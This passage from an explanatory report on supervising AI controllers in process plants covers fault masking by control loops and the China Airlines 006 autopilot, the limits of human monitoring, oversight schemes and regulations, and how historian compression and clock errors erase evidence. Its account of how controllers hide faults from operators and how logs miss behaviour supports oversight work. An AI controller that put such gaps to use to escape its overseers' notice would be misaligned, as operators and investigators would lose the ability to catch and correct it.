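where *A* is the area of the metal, *ΔT* is the average temperature difference between the steam and the liquid, and *U* measures how easily heat crosses the metal. Fouling lowers *U*. The loop holds the outlet at 80°C, so *Q* has to stay the same for a constant flow of liquid, and the only way to achieve this is to raise *ΔT*. The valve opens further, the steam pressure rises and the steam gets hotter. With invented but plausible numbers, it might go like this:

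| Time | Outlet temperature | Steam valve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80°C | 50% open |
| 2 weeks | 80°C | 65% open |
| 4 weeks | 80°C | 80% open |
| 6 weeks | 80°C | 95% open |
| 6 weeks and 5 days | 80°C, about to fall | 100% open |

An alarm on low outlet temperature stays silent throughout this period and sounds only once the valve is fully open and the liquid starts to cool. By then the exchanger has no spare capacity. An operator could have spotted the problem weeks earlier from the valve position, but only by comparing it with the load, since a larger or colder flow of liquid would also open the valve.

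The usual methods of checking for fouling have the same limitation. *Monitoring fouling in heat exchangers under temperature control* (2022) explains that these methods track the rate of heat transfer, which temperature control holds constant, and proposes monitoring the pressure drop and the thermal load instead.

The effect can hide a fault across a whole plant. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a simulated fault on the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark model of a chemical plant. The cooling water entering a condenser suddenly changes temperature. About ten hours later, all 41 sensor measurements are back to their pre-fault values, and only the flow of cooling water still shows the fault. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), which uses the same simulated plant, discusses "masked faults", where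 the control loops hold the main readings steady although the plant now responds differently to its controls. Its experiments add a small random signal to one setpoint and record the plant's response.

An AI controller can mask a fault more thoroughly than a single loop can. If it controls several valves, it can spread the compensation among them so that none gets near 95%. If engineers then retrain it on data from the fouled weeks, the new model will treat a fouled exchanger as normal. Similarly, with the 47°F setpoint, the controller compensated for the faulty calibration so well that the supply temperature gave no reason to fix the sensor. If a technician later fixed it, the same setpoint would produce water 2°F too warm until the controller adapted.

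### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, an autopilot kept the crew of a Boeing 747 from noticing a growing imbalance until it was almost too late. China Airlines flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles when the outer engine on the right wing lost power. The three remaining engines pushed the nose to the right. A pilot would normally correct for this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to bank the aircraft left.

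The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next two minutes from the flight recorder.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's maximum | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
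| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the bank angle hardly changed while the autopilot turned the wheel to its stop. The wheel was holding the bank angle steady, just as the steam valve held the outlet at 80°C. Once the autopilot could correct no further, the aircraft rolled to the right.

The captain was watching the falling airspeed. According to the NTSB, the wheel was the only other thing in the cockpit that would have shown the situation getting worse, and it was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan. When the captain switched the autopilot off at 10:14:50, the aircraft had already rolled far onto its side. It fell more than 30,000 feet before the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

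The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's distraction and failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Masking is only part of the explanation, because the attitude indicator did show the roll for the last 50 seconds. By then, however, the minute when the crew could most easily have acted had passed.

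### How much of the difficulty comes from learning

Machine learning is not the only thing that makes automatic controllers hard to follow. The autopilot on flight 006 was not trained on data, and an engineer could have written down its rules, but its behavior still misled an experienced crew.

Learned policies have some advantages over human operators. If engineers fix the weights and turn off random exploration, the same inputs always give the same outputs, and they can run the policy through millions of simulated situations before it controls real equipment. They can't test a human operator this way. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned controller for industrial compressed air by disturbing its inputs and estimating how much each one influenced its decisions. The paper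 found the policy physically plausible and within the system's boundaries. Like operator training, tests of this kind can't cover every situation.

Human operators also act without giving reasons. Someone with twenty years on a distillation tower may close a valve slightly because the plant "feels" wrong. A colleague can at least ask why, though the operator's answer may be a guess made afterwards.

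A more telling comparison is with model-predictive control (MPC), a common form of the optimising control described earlier. MPC uses an explicit model of the process to plan a series of moves, carries out the first and then plans again. Many operators already find it opaque. *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) refers to numerous reports of operators switching it off because they could not understand what it was doing. The complaint goes back at least to 2002, when Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, in *The MPC elucidator*, presented a support system for operators whose MPC displays consisted largely of tables of numbers. Engineers can struggle too, because large controllers are hard to troubleshoot unless staff can interpret the optimiser's solution, as O’Connor and Gopaluni note in *Interactive Visualization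 for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*.

Comparing a neural network with an MPC system that does the same job is one way to isolate the effect of learning. The MPC system would also move many outputs together, run close to its limits, and compensate for a fouled exchanger. The historian would still have no record of the commands the controller didn't send, and some of the controller's moves would probably still surprise the operators.

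But an engineer who looked into a surprising move could read the MPC system's model. One line might be that opening a certain valve by 1% raises a temperature by half a degree after ten minutes. The engineer could check that figure against the plant, find out which limit was forcing the move, and correct the model if it was wrong. A neural network has no such line, so engineers have to work out its behaviour by experiment. The MPC system would also keep its model until somebody changed it, whereas daily retraining can alter a learned policy in ways that nobody chose or noticed.

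These two problems seem to be the ones that learning adds, and companies can avoid some of both by limiting what the learned part does. *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023) predicted that deep reinforcement learning was unlikely to replace PID or MPC but might help to tune them. The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi shows that direct control can work in at least one plant. Still, if a neural network only sets the gains of a PI loop, an operator can check the valve's movements by hand, even if nobody can explain why the network chose those gains.

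## What people can be relied on to do when they supervise automation

An operator may miss a fault even with enough time and a controller simple enough to follow, because people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens in process plants and aircraft, decades before either used learned controllers. Researchers still start from her paper, though they disagree about how far its warnings apply in real control rooms.

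### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable and inefficient. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operators keep the rest, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job. Mostly, the operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and people tend to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Suppose the operator of the tank has not touched the inlet valve for a year and has to bring the level down from 75% to 50%. They may close the valve too far, see the level drop past the target and then open it too far.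 After that, it is hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's corrections are causing the swings.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has been watching an automatic system and suddenly has to act doesn't get that time.

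Bainbridge thought watching was the more seriously flawed job, though it looks like the easier one, and wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster and more precisely. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge those decisions by.

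A learned policy strengthens this point, since it has no written rules to check. But "impossible" is too strong for a process like the slow tank, where the operator has time to act on the level alone. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown where a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response at any cost, and argued against building the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

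Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from selected studies and anecdotes. In one anecdote, managers had to be present at a plant at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge does not estimate how often supervision fails, so readers can use the paper to identify where trouble is likely but not to judge how much to expect.

### How supervision breaks down

Several different things can go wrong with a supervisor, over very different lengths of time.

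Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, fades within minutes. Bainbridge, citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Mackworth's volunteers only had to look for small, infrequent signals, and they caught fewer as time went on, though they still caught some. A control room offers more variety, so half an hour is not a precise limit for operators, but their shifts can last 12 hours.

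Over-reliance, which researchers also call complacency, can affect an operator who is wide awake. It develops because the automation has been reliable, so operators trust it and turn their attention to other things. This is often a reasonable choice. If operators check an AI controller every 15 minutes around the clock, they make about 35,000 checks a year. If the controller has one serious fault a year, nearly all of those checks find nothing, and few people would keep making them carefully. Requiring operators to pay attention doesn't help much. Companies have long required them to log readings, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

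An operator can also lose track of the process. Someone controlling a tank by hand knows that demand rose an hour ago, that the valve has been sticking and that the level will probably dip before the end of the shift. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. People build it largely by acting and seeing the results, so a person who only watches tends to have less of it.

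Mode confusion happens when an attentive operator is wrong about which rules the automation is following. Suppose the tank's AI controller has one mode that holds the level near 50% and an energy-saving mode that lets the level vary between 35% and 65%. An operator who believes the controller is in the first mode would take a level of 38% for a fault, while one who wrongly believes it is in energy-saving mode might ignore a real fault. A learned controller can also switch between kinds of behaviour without showing the operator, as Google's cooling controller could when it ran its experiments.

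Skill loss takes months or years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have their skills. The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi is in a similar position, since operators who joined after the AI took over in 2022 may never have adjusted its valves by hand on a normal shift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central dilemma that using an AI system can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The paper cites a 2025 study of endoscopists as a sign that this happens in safety-critical work.

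These problems make one another worse. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), a paper on nuclear control rooms, links complacency and mode confusion to a loss of situation awareness. But a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. An alarm on the tank's level helps an operator whose attention has wandered, but it doesn't restore lost skills. Regular manual control maintains those skills but doesn't show which mode the AI is in. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice from ordinary work.

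### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If Bainbridge was right, people should cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more of their work. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They measure the degree of automation partly by which stages of a task it covers. On the tank, from the earliest stage to the latest, a system might pick out the readings that matter, predict the level in 20 minutes, choose a valve position or move the valve.

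In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated those ranks with the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 that it fell with every step.

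| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but results varied a good deal between experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, four found no change and two found an improvement. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

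When the researchers looked only at experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This would matter for an advisory AI, because a system that recommends valve positions is already choosing actions. But the figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a laboratory study included in the meta-analysis, found that people recovered worse when the automation had been carrying out the actions, while automating the choice of action went with better awareness. If the same holds in plants, typing in the AI's settings by hand for six months may have prepared Yokkaichi's operators better than only reading its recommendations would have.

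*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close and left the student to decide whether to act; for the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts. Students whose automation resolved conflicts took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to fix the ones it missed than the other students did, with no significant difference in how many they fixed. A 12-second delay would hardly matter on the slow tank, but it is about 15% of the 78 seconds that Spain's grid operators had.

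The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation every three minutes. When a student's workload rose one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by about 43%. A one-point rise in fatigue cut the odds by about 29%. This fits poorly with the idea that supervisors fail mainly because they have too little to do. The findings are not very secure, however, because an earlier study by Griffiths and others found no effect of workload, and the new study did not reproduce the earlier one's results on fatigue and trust.

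### Evidence from nuclear control rooms

Results have been different for experienced operators in realistic simulators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, with varying degrees of help from a computer system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction that it would fall, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

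The slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had already described that experiment and three others. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when crews had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases, but expert review of these did not show the expected drop in performance. In another experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures, although most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed crews. The researchers also tried to score six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, and found that different formulas could justify almost any ranking. They began to doubt whether "degree of automation" means much in a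 plant where dozens of automatic devices act at once.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment published in 2020 had not tested the lumberjack effect. The crews faced a valve that stuck open in the plant, while the computer system helping them kept working properly. Good support should help people deal with a stuck valve, so it is unsurprising that more of it did no harm. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators how important various readings were, which a well-trained person might know without knowing their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, possibly too few to detect a difference. When asked directly, the operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

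The objection about the valve seems the most important one for AI control. The nuclear experiment covers only faults in the plant while the automation works, not faults in the automation itself. It gives some reassurance that automation need not make trained crews worse at handling a broken pump, but much less that they would notice an AI controller had started choosing bad setpoints.

### Why laboratory and control-room results differ

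The air traffic control experiment with students and the nuclear experiment published in 2020 differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Griffiths and colleagues | Jamieson and Skraaning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students | Licensed nuclear operators |
| Preparation | About two hours | Professional training and a licence |
| Organisation | One person alone | A crew |
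| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
| Effect of more automation on handling it | Slower | No difference found |

Training and teamwork probably account for part of the gap. Licensed operators don't have to learn how a reactor behaves from the automation, and when one crew member's attention lapses, a colleague may still be alert. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning go further, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one can't predict performance in the other. That seems too sweeping, because fatigue affects licensed operators too, even though Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from laboratory work.

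Both settings also differ from the job of supervising a good AI controller. The students' automation failed on one conflict in five, often enough to keep anyone suspicious, while an AI controller on a plant might run for years without a serious fault. Crews in a simulator know that researchers are watching and probably expect something to break. Either condition would make people more alert than they would be on an uneventful night shift. In a more realistic test, experienced operators would supervise a learned controller for months before researchers introduced a subtle error into its commands. Such a test would be expensive and, on a real plant, hard to justify.

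For now, the nuclear results are a good reason not to assume that automation always dulls experienced operators, but they only weakly support relying on those operators as the main protection against a faulty controller.

### Intervening during the action or setting limits before it

Companies can respond to these weaknesses by giving supervisors better conditions, or by having people exercise control at a time when they do it better. Two 2026 papers develop these approaches. The approaches are less opposed than they appear, and three researchers, Kevin Baum, Markus Langer and Johann Laux, worked on both papers.

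Gaube and colleagues focus on what a person needs to monitor a system and intervene. The right information has to arrive in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that can work in the situation. Operators who must get a manager's permission before switching off the AI may lack the authority. With the fast tank, authority would not help because the tank would overflow before the response was complete.

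Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a person such as an operator corrects or stops individual outputs. In the systemic layer, engineers study data over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual obligations. People in one layer can pass a problem to another, so an operator who can't explain an odd valve movement can refer it to the engineers. Gaube and colleagues tried their scheme on paper in four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In a hiring example, writing down everyone's role showed that two overseers might each leave the checking to the other. These exercises can improve a design, but they don't measure whether the resulting oversight prevents harm.

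Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, doubt that oversight can rely mainly on real-time intervention once a system acts continuously. An autonomous system has little point if a person reviews its every action, but reviewing only overall patterns reveals some harms too late. They propose that the person responsible decide beforehand which rules, constraints and values the system must respect and when it must hand over to a human, then review the logs afterwards and revise the rules.

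Someone supervising an AI secretary that handles dozens of emails an hour can set rules for it in advance. Process engineers have done much the same for decades with interlocks, which enforce limits that somebody chose beforehand. Their job is easier in one respect, because "keep the level below 90%" is far simpler to write down than a rule about which emails are confidential.

Much of this dispute depends on how fast the worst credible fault develops. If it is too fast for an operator, as on the fast tank, assigning a person to intervene would create what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control. That person has the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm, and may become the scapegoat afterwards. Baum and colleagues would instead hold the people who set the rules answerable for the results, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.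 In a plant, that would move responsibility from the operator on shift to the engineers and managers who chose the limits.

Real-time intervention is worth keeping on the slow tank because limits catch only the problems that the people who set them thought of. An unjustified setpoint of 75% is allowed if the cap is 80%, but an operator with an hour to spare may still notice that it makes no sense. When a heat exchanger fouls over six weeks, operators see little change in any single shift, so engineers who compare weeks of data are more likely to catch it under either scheme.

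Setting limits in advance can also fail, and Baum and colleagues group the failures into specification, translation, compliance and inspection. On the tank, an engineer might choose the wrong limit (specification), or choose the right one but tie it to a faulty sensor (translation). The controller might exceed the limit anyway (compliance), or the review might miss the breach because the log left out the relevant reading (inspection).

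Handing control to a human when a condition trips also brings back Bainbridge's problem, because that person may not have been following the process. The condition therefore needs to trip early enough for them to catch up, which can take much longer than pressing a button. If there isn't time, handing over to a fallback controller makes more sense.

### What authorities ask of companies

In December 2025, nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It offers voluntary advice to companies that run critical infrastructure such as power and water. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

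The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where an AI system is changing control logic, they recommend creating points at which a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. On the slow tank, for example, the AI might need approval to raise the setpoint above 60%. The agencies also tell companies to define in advance when a process should return to conventional automation or manual operation, such as when the AI's performance falls below a set level, and to make sure that it can.

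CISA and the other agencies are also concerned about skill loss. They advise companies to maintain operators' manual skills and train operators to check AI output by other means, including separate instruments and their own senses. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

This advice is sensible but leaves the hardest choices to the company. It gives no figure for how much time an operator needs at an intervention point, and no method for choosing the threshold at which the AI should lose control. Its worked example of monitoring is a system that predicts maintenance needs and can only read plant data, which is much easier to supervise than an AI controller. The agencies also advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop. A plant can follow that advice if the process can wait for a person to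 respond. To achieve the same aim on a fast process, the plant needs interlocks and a fallback controller, or it has to keep the AI out of the loop.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Providers must also build in automatic logging. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

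Many AI controllers in industry may fall outside these duties. As adopted, the Act's high-risk list covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list chemical plants as such. The Act separately covers AI safety components in products such as machinery and pressure equipment, where EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. An AI controller that saves steam on a distillation tower with independent interlocks might not count as a safety component, while one whose failure could endanger people more plausibly would. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose and the equipment it belongs to.

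The 2024 text applied the high-risk duties from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore take its deadline from the latest amended text.

Article 14 also leaves open how a person should oversee something too fast to follow. A stop button on the fast tank's controller might satisfy an inspector, but it would not prevent an overflow. Baum and colleagues say that setting limits beforehand and reviewing the results arguably counts as human oversight under the Act.

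## Recording what the controller did

Engineers who set a controller's limits in advance need a record to check afterwards how it behaved within them. A plant's data historian already stores thousands of measurements. But historians were first designed when disk space was expensive, and they often discard details that an engineer would need to judge an AI controller.

### From the valve to the archive

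A sensor measures the position of the tank's inlet valve continuously, but the control system reads the sensor only at intervals, in scans, so the record misses whatever the valve does between them. One of the computers that handle the reading then adds a time stamp. If the computer that collects data for the historian adds it, any network delay makes the valve appear to move later than it did.

Two filters then determine which readings are kept. The exception filter compares each reading with the last one it passed on and drops it if the change is smaller than a set amount. A reading that gets through becomes the snapshot, the latest value the historian has. The second filter, compression, then determines whether the previous snapshot goes into the permanent archive. Bregenzer (2023) writes in *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance*, a presentation from the historian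 vendor AVEVA, that compression should remove instrument and process noise but keep any change that matters. When someone later requests a trend, the historian draws straight lines between the points it kept.

### How swinging-door compression works

Many historians decide what to keep with a method called swinging-door compression. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, describe the original version. The company first chooses a deviation *D*, the error it will tolerate. The historian then works as follows:

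1. It takes the last stored reading, $y_a$ at time $t_a$, and places one hinge at $y_a + D$ and another at $y_a - D$.
2. As readings arrive, it swings a line (a "door") from the upper hinge so that the line stays on or above every reading since $t_a$. A second door, from the lower hinge, stays on or below every reading.
3. While the doors converge or run parallel, it stores nothing.
4. When a new reading forces the doors wider than parallel, it stores the reading before that one and starts again from there.

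The slopes of the upper and lower doors are

$$U = \max_i \frac{y_i - (y_a + D)}{t_i - t_a}, \qquad L = \min_i \frac{y_i - (y_a - D)}{t_i - t_a}$$

and the historian stores a point when *U* becomes greater than *L*.

Suppose the valve swings 0.4% either side of 40%, once every 40 seconds. The control system scans it every 10 seconds, the exception filter lets every reading through, and *D* is 0.5%.

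| Time since last stored reading | Valve position | Upper door, *U* (% per minute) | Lower door, *L* (% per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0% (stored) | – | – |
| 10 s | 40.4% | −0.60 | 5.40 |
| 20 s | 40.0% | −0.60 | 1.50 |
| 30 s | 39.6% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 40 s | 40.0% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 50 s | 40.4% | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| 70 s | 39.6% | −0.12 | 0.09 |

The upper door always slopes down and the lower door always slopes up, so *U* never exceeds *L* and the historian stores no new points. The trend shows a flat line at 40% even though the valve goes through 2,160 cycles a day. If the last stored reading had been a peak of 40.4%, the historian would have stored one more point, at 40.0%, and no others after that.

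The oscillation disappears completely only if the last stored reading lies within 0.1 percentage points of the middle of the swing. Products also differ. AVEVA's *Compression testing* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which the doors hinge on the last stored value itself. With that version, a 0.5% setting would completely remove only swings of up to about 0.25% either side of the middle. An engineer therefore needs to know both the version and the setting the plant uses before drawing conclusions from a flat line.

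A small, regular oscillation is worth recording because it can be an early sign of a sticking valve or a badly tuned controller. Storage is now cheap enough to do this, but recording settings tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. A columnist in Control Global complained in 2019 that engineers still accepted 10-second sampling and a 1% compression deviation "for no reason except habit".

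### What compression does to later analysis

Thornhill and colleagues took three uncompressed flow records from BP plants, each nearly three hours long with a reading every 10 seconds, and compressed them by varying amounts. They measured compression by the compression factor, which is the number of original readings for each reading stored.

At a compression factor of 10, the reconstructed trend missed many of the swings in a flow that oscillated about every 200 seconds. Compression also reduced the variance of the data and shifted the mean by a few per cent of the standard deviation. Engineers often look for leaks by checking for small shifts in the mean, so compression could make them suspect a leak that does not exist.

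Another test looks for non-linear behaviour, which can reveal a faulty valve. Two of the three flows passed it before compression but failed once the compression factor reached four, which could send a technician to inspect a healthy valve. The third flow came from a loop with a sticking valve. This flow stayed at one value for a while and then jumped, and straight lines reproduced the pattern well even at a factor of 10. So compression can hide some faults, preserve signs of others and create signs of faults that aren't there.

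Thornhill and colleagues recommend using archived data only if it has a factor of three or less, and even then with caution. That threshold is based on only three flows, so it is approximate, but many archives far exceed it. Of 21 measurements from another company, Celanese Canada, only five had a factor of three or less, and the highest was about 94.

An engineer who receives old data without knowing the settings can estimate the factor by counting the readings that lie exactly on a straight line between their neighbours, since real measurements rarely do. This check is sensible before training a learned controller on an archive or using the archive to decide whether a controller has behaved normally.

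### Aliasing

Even with compression off, the record misses what happens between scans. Suppose the valve swings between 38% and 42% once a second, and the control system also scans it once a second. Every scan catches the valve at the same point in its swing, so the record shows a steady valve. If the scans coincide with the peaks, the record shows 42% rather than the average of 40%.

If a valve cycles once a second and the scans come every 1.1 seconds, each scan catches the valve a tenth of a cycle further on. The record shows a smooth wave that repeats every 11 seconds. Engineers call this aliasing, and no analysis of those readings alone can distinguish the false slow wave from a real one.

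To avoid recording a false wave, operators need more than two readings per cycle of the fastest movement, the same rule Senders applied to human observers. In practice engineers want more, perhaps ten readings a second for a 1 Hz swing. They can also smooth the signal before the scan, which removes the false wave but also hides the real one. A controller that issues a command every 50 milliseconds can move equipment back and forth up to ten times a second, so a once-a-second record of its commands could be badly misleading.

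### Event recorders and clocks

When a breaker opens or a pump stops, investigators mainly need to know exactly when it happened. A sequence-of-events recorder detects each such change and timestamps it without waiting for a scan.

Suppose an AI controller sends a pump a sudden command to speed up, and 40 milliseconds later the pump's electric drive shuts itself down because the current is too high. The command probably caused the shutdown. If the shutdown had come first, the controller might have been reacting to a loss of flow. A historian that scans every 10 seconds cannot show which event came first, but an event recorder accurate to a millisecond can.

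Now suppose the drive's clock is 100 milliseconds slow. It stamps the shutdown 60 milliseconds before the command, and an investigator who trusts the stamps would blame the pump and clear the controller. Printing more decimal places doesn't help, since a stamp can give the time to a thousandth of a second and still be wrong by a minute. Two stamps establish an order only if

$$|t_1 - t_2| > \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

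where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the largest errors the two clocks can have. Even a reliable order only rules out causes that came too late, because an earlier event need not have caused a later one.

Investigators have had this problem on power grids, including after the Iberian blackout. The US federal energy regulator agreed that coarse time stamps and a lack of high-speed data had "hindered event analysis" at solar, wind and battery plants, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024). NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and its resulting standard, *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, requires most recording devices at these plants to keep within one millisecond of standard time. Records from two such devices can establish the order of events more than two milliseconds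 apart.

The standard allows individual inverters, the units that connect solar panels or batteries to the grid, a timing error of 100 milliseconds. The recorded times of events at two inverters therefore have to be more than 200 milliseconds apart for anyone to know which came first, and a controller with a 50-millisecond loop makes four decisions in that time.

### Recorder rules for grids, aircraft and vehicles

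No general rule sets how often a plant historian must sample. Authorities have been more specific where accidents are public and several organisations need the same evidence.

| Recorder | How often it records | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Plant historian | The company decides, and 10 s is a common habit | Whatever passes the filters, for as long as the company chooses |
| Grid fault recorder (NERC) | 64 samples per cycle, or 3,840 a second at 60 Hz | At least 2 s around each trigger, retrievable for 20 days |
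| Continuous grid recorder (NERC) | At least 60 values a second | The whole period, retrievable for 20 days |
| Airliner flight data recorder (US) | Typically between once and eight times a second | 25 hours of operation |
| Automated-vehicle recorder (draft UN rule) | Each listed event, plus detailed data around a trigger | Includes images from 7 s before to 7 s after the trigger |

The NERC standard took effect in April 2025, with compliance phased in, as Ianni explains in *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*. Without it, owners of the plants it covers would have little reason to pay for recorders that mainly help other people's investigations.

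Aircraft recorders sample more slowly. CustomsMobile's *Airplane Flight Recorder Specification*, a copy of one of the US tables, lists heading once a second and vertical acceleration eight times a second. But US airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record 88 different measurements, according to eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*. These include the modes of the automatic flight controls and the forces pilots apply to their own controls, so investigators can distinguish the autopilot's actions from the crew's. That distinction matters just as much in a plant where an operator and an AI controller can both move a valve.

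Cockpit voice recorders that keep too little sound can overwrite evidence before investigators know they need it. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and had overwritten the approach before the airline learned how serious the incident was. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum to 25 hours on new aircraft. It cites a list of 14 events from 2003 to 2018 in which recordings were overwritten, and at least 14 later investigations hampered by the same problem. The longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more per aircraft. A plant could also lose the detailed log of a near miss if nobody recognises the incident in time.

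The crash recorders in ordinary cars are poorly suited to automated driving. They typically save data only after a crash severe enough to deploy the airbags, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*). The UN rule for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, also does not require them to record the date and time of the event.

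The planned recorder for automated vehicles would log when the driving system was in control, when it asked a person to take over and when it fell back to a safe manoeuvre. It would also save detailed data around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 correction that makes images mandatory for 14 seconds around the trigger. UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN body had adopted the wider rules on automated driving, but the regulation is not yet final. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

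Industry would like to keep less data. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that "excessive or non-essential" retention would raise storage costs. The suppliers have an obvious interest in this, but images from a whole fleet are expensive to keep.

### What an AI controller's log has to add

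Conventional recorders track the equipment, but a learned controller's log also has to preserve how it reached each decision. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, notes that without a human driver, the driving system may be the only source of information about a collision. A companion SAE document, *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)*, recommends 39 data elements that cover what the system "saw" and "did".

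For an AI controller in a plant, a sufficient log would contain at least the following.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
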